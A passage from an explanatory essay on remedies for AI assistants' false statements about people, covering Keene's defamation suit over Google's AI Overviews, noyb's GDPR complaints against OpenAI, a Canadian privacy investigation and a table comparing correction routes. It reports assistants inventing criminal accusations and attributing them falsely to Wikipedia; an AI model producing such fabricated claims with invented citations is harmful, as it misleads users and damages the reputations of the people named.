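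According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he himself was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If he is right, Google may have given him the other man's sentence and added a citation that made the claim look checked. Readers who know how carefully Wikipedia's editors are supposed to treat accusations would have had more reason to believe the claim.

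Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. He sued that year. In January 2026 Google argued that its warnings meant ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as statements of fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed because the two sides disagreed about whether any warning had appeared. The judge treated Keene as a limited-purpose public figure, so Keene has to prove actual malice.

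In a new complaint in October, Keene alleged that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole. He alleged that other overviews in July and September connected him with gun dealing, a weapons conspiracy and running a drug business. Keene says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence. Google hadn't responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

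If these allegations are accurate, notice-and-blocking would have helped with some of the answers. The June 2026 overview used almost the same words as the May 2025 one, so even a crude filter might have caught it. But the sentence began with "He", so a filter that looked for Keene's name next to "life sentence" would have missed it. No filter built from his 2025 complaints would have stopped the later claims about guns, because they were new.

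The 22 answers also accuse Starbuck of many different things. Someone in his position can report each new accusation only after somebody has read it, so the company's corrections always come late. Once someone shows that an assistant repeatedly invents accusations against them, the company should require a source for every accusation against that person instead of correcting claims one at a time. Wikipedia's administrators do something similar when they protect a biography that people keep vandalising, rather than just undoing each edit.

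### The right to correction in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives the novelist a different kind of claim. Personal data must be accurate, and people can require whoever processes it to correct or erase what isn't. The company normally has a month to respond. The error can be as minor as a wrong date of birth, and she doesn't have to prove that anybody read the false statement, that it hurt her reputation or that the company was at fault.

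The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, over a wrong date of birth. ChatGPT kept inventing a birthday for a public figure instead of saying it didn't know. DailyAI's *OpenAI sued for false info but says the problem can't be fixed* reported that OpenAI said it couldn't stop ChatGPT from making inaccurate statements about the person, and couldn't or wouldn't identify the training data behind them. OpenAI offered to filter answers that mentioned the person's name, but said this would also block everything else about the person. Users discovered the name filters in ChatGPT seven months later.

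noyb complained again in March 2025, this time in Norway and for a man with no public role. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer described him as a convicted murderer. It included his real home town and the correct number of children, so anyone who knew him would have recognised him. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for questions about people and no longer gave that answer. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete it.

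The worry that a false claim could stay in a model and resurface is reasonable, given how easily "forgotten" facts have come back in experiments. But an authority probably couldn't enforce an order to remove the claim from the model, because nobody can look up what a model contains about a particular person. An order about the assistant's answers would be more useful, because somebody can test them.

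Neither complaint seems to have produced a published decision. OpenAI's European office is in Dublin, so the Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where it was still pending in March 2025. Enforcing the right to a correction can take years, so it doesn't help much when a false claim could affect a decision made sooner, such as whether to invite someone to a festival.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their personal information. OpenAI had tested its models on topics like mathematics and history, but had never assessed their general accuracy about people. When someone with a common name asked what the training data contained about them, OpenAI would confirm only that the name was there. The investigation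 covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but a company that changed its model without changing its complaint procedure would still have the same problem.

### Compared with complaining to Wikipedia

The novelist has now complained about both her Wikipedia biography and ChatGPT's answer. The table compares these two ways of seeking a correction with Volokh's proposal, which no company is known to follow.

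| | Wikipedia | OpenAI's form | Notice-and-blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Volunteer editors | The company | The company, then a court if she sues |
| What she has to show | That the source doesn't support the claim | Her identity, the chat, and why the claim is wrong | Enough for the company to check that the claim is false |
| Are the reasons public? | Usually, on the talk page | No | Only if she sues |
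| Does the correction last? | Yes, unless an editor restores the claim | She can't easily tell | Until the model words the claim differently |
| Where she can appeal | A noticeboard, then administrators | A data-protection authority, in some countries | A court |

OpenAI's form has the advantage of being private, unlike a talk page. Employees whose job is to answer complaints are also likely to be more dependable than volunteers who may not be watching the page. But they work for the company that made the mistake, and nobody else can see whether they treat a novelist and a politician alike. OpenAI could publish its decisions without names, with a line or two explaining each. It could also report the number of requests about false claims separately from other requests.

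On Wikipedia, she can check whether the correction has lasted by looking at the page. This is harder to check with ChatGPT. Suppose 2% of its answers about her still contain the false claim after the correction. If she asks 20 times and the answers are independent, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that she sees nothing wrong, in which case she will probably conclude that the problem is fixed. She would have to ask about 230 times to bring that chance below 1%. To be thorough, she would also have to vary the wording and repeat the test with each new model.

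OpenAI could run those questions automatically and write to her if the claim came back.
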